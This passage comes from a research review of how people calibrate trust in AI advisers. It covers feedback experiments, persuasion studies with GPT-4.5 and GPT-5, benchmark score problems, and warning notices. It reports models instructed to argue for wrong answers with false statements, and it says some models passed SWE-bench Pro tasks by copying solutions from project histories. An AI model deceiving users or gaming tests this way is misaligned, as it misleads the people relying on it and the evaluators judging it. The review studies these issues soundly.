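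A running total might soften this reaction. If an AI has been right eight times out of nine, one more error lowers its score from 89% to 80%, which the user can see is still good. Stating the AI's accuracy in advance may also help. Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who had tried the algorithm on easier displays early on, and those who had seen more mistakes did not seem to ask for less help later. Liang and colleagues think this is because the stated accuracy of 70% had led students to expect mistakes, but every student knew that figure, so there is no comparison group that didn't.

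### Where feedback gets lost

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their experiment with the three-task assistant, in which people seemed to revise their estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They describe three ways feedback can fail: the user's belief may not change, it may change too little, or it may change while her reliance on the assistant stays the same.

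After 67% of the 7,200 trials, people gave exactly the same estimate of the AI's accuracy as before. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at the estimates that did change, the average revision was about 95% of what Bayes' rule prescribes. The "half as far" figure therefore combines many estimates that didn't change with a smaller number that changed a lot.

This doesn't prove that people revise correctly when they do revise, because excluding unchanged estimates selects for larger revisions. Some unchanged estimates may also hide a small change of mind, since people round their answers and get tired of moving a slider.

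However, participants who never changed an estimate in 30 trials were still off by about 30 points, on average, at the end of a task. The others started equally far off but ended 21 points off. Both groups had seen equally surprising results, so the first group had no less reason to change their estimates.

The reanalysis has little evidence on the third failure because it does not model beliefs and delegation together. The bread-shop experiment may be an example, since trust was higher but there was no detectable change in use. The opposite happened in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, where people depended more on an aid as it improved and less on one that was getting worse, while their trust ratings stayed flat.

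More information may not close the gap between belief and reliance. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers. In one experiment, participants learned about the advisers from feedback after every trial. In the other, they could also read a description of each adviser's characteristics and of their own. Participants adjusted to different advisers, but even with the descriptions they gave their own judgment too much weight and did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual decisions. A running score with both totals would give users less information than these participants had.

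Biswas and colleagues suggest trying cumulative summaries or prompts to reflect for beliefs that don't change, but they tested neither. In their study, people were more likely to change an estimate when the outcome was far from what they expected. For someone who expects 80% accuracy, a single error is 80 points away. A summary of five right answers out of ten is only 30 points away, although it is much stronger evidence against the 80%. A summary could therefore change fewer beliefs than a single error if people respond to distance, but it should change more if they respond to the strength of the evidence.

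### When the feedback stops

The case for periodic rounds depends on two assumptions, that reliance drifts after feedback ends and that another round corrects the drift. No experiment appears to have tested either assumption.

Several studies gave feedback and then stopped. Subjects in the speed-dating experiments saw one feedback screen and then judged twenty more dates, and Li and colleagues' participants did ten tasks with feedback and then thirty without. In Liang and colleagues' first experiments, students practised with feedback and then worked through several blocks without it, with a reminder of the 70% figure before each block that included the algorithm. None of these studies gave a second round of feedback, and their main results are averages over the whole period after the feedback, which can't show whether reliance changed during that period. Altintas and colleagues removed the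 AI for the last ten days, so they couldn't measure reliance on it then.

There is therefore no measured rate of drift, and the need for reinforcement is only an inference, which models of learning don't clearly support. Under the delta rule, which described many people's estimates in the maritime experiments, an estimate changes only when a new outcome arrives, so it should stay the same when feedback stops.

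Drift would need some other cause. Users might forget the score, or start to judge the AI by how often it agrees with them, as Lu and Yin's subjects did when they had no accuracy figure. In the second case, reliance would rise among people who often agree with the AI and fall among the rest, and a group average could hide both changes.

A five-day experiment could settle this. Everyone would work with the same AI and get feedback on every case on the first day. On each later day, participants would do ten warm-up cases, under conditions that differ by group, and then 40 more cases.

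| Group | Ten warm-up cases | The next 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback stops | No answers | No answers |
| Reminder | No answers, but the first day's scores for user and AI | No answers |
| Refresher round | Right answers shown | No answers |
| Constant feedback | Right answers shown | Right answers shown |

The researchers would compare switch fractions on the 40 cases, separating those where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. They should also compare each person's early and late reliance, so that opposite changes don't cancel out. If people in the first group drifted and the reminder prevented it, they had probably forgotten the scores. If only the refresher prevented it, they needed new evidence. The experiment would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups.

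A second version could lower the AI's accuracy from 90% to 70% on the third day without telling anyone. The reminder would then mislead people. The refresher would need more than ten cases to reveal the drop reliably, because an AI with 70% accuracy still gets at least eight out of ten right 38% of the time.

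## Chat assistants: no feedback, and scores that describe other tasks

People who use a chat assistant rarely get even one day of feedback, let alone a refresher round. Jones and colleagues studied how this lack of feedback affects reliance when the assistant can argue for its answer.

### Five conversations with the same assistant

The participants in the first three experiments were students at a US university. Each answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Students got only about half right.

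Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and could change the answer afterwards. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for an answer they had picked, with false statements if necessary. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. It agreed with the student's first answer in two of those four. Students in the feedback groups learned the right answer after each conversation.

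In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the assistant always argued against the student's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student changed it to agree with the assistant. Since every student started out disagreeing with the assistant, this measure is a switch fraction based on one case per person.

In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one she was surest of among those she had answered correctly, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many people switched. The last two rows come from a fourth experiment with online participants.

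| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 people) | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 (123 people) | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

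Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who would get it. Students who got feedback followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Students who got none followed the bad one slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. Each group had only about 50 people, so the data would fit a true difference of up to about 10 points in the good assistant's favour. Students may have learned a little without feedback, but much less than with it.

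The students did notice some of the errors. Even in the groups without feedback, the assistant in the earlier conversations of Experiment 3 persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. In Experiment 2, students who had talked to the always-wrong assistant said that it made incorrect statements more often than students with the always-right one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet both groups were equally likely to follow the assistant in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can feel sure enough to keep their own answer without concluding that the adviser is unreliable, and that they draw that conclusion only after someone confirms the error. A displayed track record might provide that confirmation, but the experiments did not include one.

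Feedback also showed students how accurate they were themselves. The researchers chose the first four questions so that every student had initially answered two correctly and two incorrectly. A student with feedback could therefore compare her own score of two out of four with the assistant's score, which was either four or zero. Based on those scores, she should defer to the assistant that was always right and ignore the one that was always wrong, and most students in Experiment 3 did so.

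The good assistant was wrong on the last question. Among students who had it, two thirds of those with feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. They couldn't have known that the assistant was wrong this time, and they had reason to doubt themselves, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The experiment shows that feedback makes people rely on an adviser according to its record, but it can't show that this improves decisions, because the better adviser was wrong on the only question that counted.

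Feedback was less effective when students were unsure. In Experiment 1, 61% switched to an assistant's answer even though that assistant had been wrong all four times.

Another 217 students in Experiment 3 saw the assistant's answer as a single line of text instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the assistant that had always been right and 6% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The assistant was more persuasive overall in conversation, but the effect of its record on switching did not differ significantly between the two formats. This is some reason to think that results from experiments with one-line predictions, such as the speed-dating ones, also apply to chat assistants.

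However, GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade the students, and they earned nothing for being right. When it argued for a wrong answer, it nearly always made false statements in support. An assistant that is wrong by accident may argue less forcefully, and someone with money at stake may check more carefully.

### The same record for a model and a person

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. The researchers didn't tell them whether the adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI.

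Over all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record also made more difference for GPT-5. In the last conversation, people followed it 35 percentage points more often if it had always been right than if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the difference was 6 points and not significant.

One reason may be that the human advisers often didn't understand the answer they had to defend. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Feedback would then have shown that an adviser was right even though their reasons had sounded poor. Jones and colleagues also consider whether people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, which would make its past results seem a better guide to its next one. If so, an accuracy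 figure might influence people more when it describes an assistant than when it describes a human expert.

Showing users a high accuracy figure may not increase their reliance much, though. In the first conversation, before GPT-5 had any track record, 83% of the people who disagreed with it adopted its answer. A low figure could affect reliance more. In the game-show experiment, disclosing an adviser's accuracy reduced switching mainly when the adviser was weak. Providers have little commercial reason to show users a low figure.

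Jones and colleagues write that research on persuasion by language models had not systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy. Their own experiments vary observed accuracy, but the effect of a stated accuracy figure in a conversation without feedback is still unknown.

### What a benchmark score measures

The performance figures that companies publish for chat assistants are mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of gradable tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Although the score looks like a stated accuracy, the test cases may differ so much from the user's own questions that the weight w in the combining formula is close to zero. Two cases from 2026 show that a score can depend on choices the user never sees, even for the tasks the benchmark covers.

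ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The set-ups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the conversation when it gets long. The score also varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% across six levels of effort in the standard set-up. In the other, it never fell below 96.7%.

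According to ARC Prize, the standard set-up compares models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, then compared this with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard set-up. GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in that set-up. OpenAI already knew how much the set-up mattered, since it had described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) how similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

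Both scores also reflect how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that the model was right 62.7% of the time. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside the games.

The other case concerns faulty test questions. SWE-bench Pro measures how well models can change the code of real software projects. Each task gives the model a written request, and the model passes if its code satisfies tests that the model may not have seen. On the 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

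In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27% of the whole set. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

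The score can be too low because some tests reject working code for not matching details that weren't in the request, and because some requests are incomplete or misleading. It can also be too high, because other tests check too little and accept unfinished code.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Its pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%. A model can pass a broken task because the test is lax, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

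Even specialists had trouble judging this score, and few users could have found its faults themselves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark with similar problems. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later.

Even if the tests were better, the tenant would learn little from the scores, because neither benchmark includes questions about rental deposits. She might take a high score as a sign of general ability, although people in the three-task experiment applied only a little of what they had learned about an AI on one task to the next.

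### From the test to the chat window

The tenant's chatbot may also perform worse than the model the testers examined. Testers usually send questions to a model through its API, a connection for programmers, while most people use a website or an app. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and repeated each question five times.

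All seven scored lower in the chat window, by 3.4 percentage points on average. For one version of ChatGPT, GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Some gaps on single benchmarks were much larger, such as 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on a test of common-sense reading.

The order of the models also changed. On the same reading test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but slightly lower in the chat window (88.3% to 89.0%). A chat user who chose Sonnet for its higher published score would have gained nothing on that test. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order.

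Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by adding the companies' presumed hidden instructions and changing the available settings, but the accuracy gap remained. They could not confirm that a company runs exactly the same model in both places, so some of the gap may come from different models.

A user can lose far more than 3.4 points in conversation with the model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false answers from AI, describes a randomized study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read about medical situations, then had to identify the likely conditions and decide what to do. The three language models in the study identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own. People using those models did so in fewer than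 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer assistants may draw out the relevant facts better. Still, a score of 94.9%, though accurate for the models, would have been badly misleading about the help people got from them. When a loan officer uses a prediction model, the system receives the same kinds of facts about every applicant. A chat assistant receives only what the user thinks to mention, so its accuracy depends partly on her. To decide which of her answers to replace with the assistant's, she therefore also has to know how well she describes her problem.

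It is unclear how much benchmark scores affect what users do. A short search found no experiment that showed people a language model's benchmark score and then measured how much they relied on the model, though one may exist. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table varied such a score. The closest experiment, by Cabrera and colleagues, used descriptions of an AI's weak spots and did not involve a chat assistant.

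Researchers have more often varied the content of the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports an experiment that varied whether the answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. A source gives the user a way to check the answer she received, which a score for other tasks cannot do.

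### "Can make mistakes"

Many assistants also show users a general notice that the answers may be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to diagnose cases. Some saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and others did not. The warning made no significant difference to how often the students took ChatGPT's advice.

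They also report a study by Spearing and colleagues of a warning about AI as a source of information. The warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. The instructions in Jones and colleagues' experiments also warned participants, "The advisor may not always be correct", and asked them to think critically. Everyone read this, so the experiments can't measure its effect, but it did not protect participants who received no feedback against an assistant that was wrong every time.

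A notice that gives no accuracy figure can change only how much people rely on an assistant overall, unless it also makes them check particular answers. Suppose a user working alone gets half of a set of yes/no questions right. When she and the assistant disagree, she adopts its answer in 80% of cases, chosen at random. After seeing a notice, she does so in only 60%.

| Assistant's accuracy | Her accuracy without the notice | Her accuracy with the notice |
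|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 30% | 34% | 38% |

The notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" is equally true of the good assistant and the bad one, but it lowers her score by eight points with the good one and raises it by four with the bad one.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two reasoning questions from the US law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a standing disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain of, and for the fourth they reworded the advice so that people had to work out the answer it implied.

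The changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell when to follow the advice, and only on the reasoning questions. In some conditions, people became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

The disclaimer's mixed results may reflect whether people could check the assistant's answer in each of Bo and colleagues' two tasks. Someone who takes a warning seriously can reread a passage to see whether the assistant's argument holds up, but she can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Unless the tenant can find and understand the law on deposits herself, she is closer to the second case. The notice then gives her a reason to doubt the chatbot but doesn't help her decide whether this answer is wrong.
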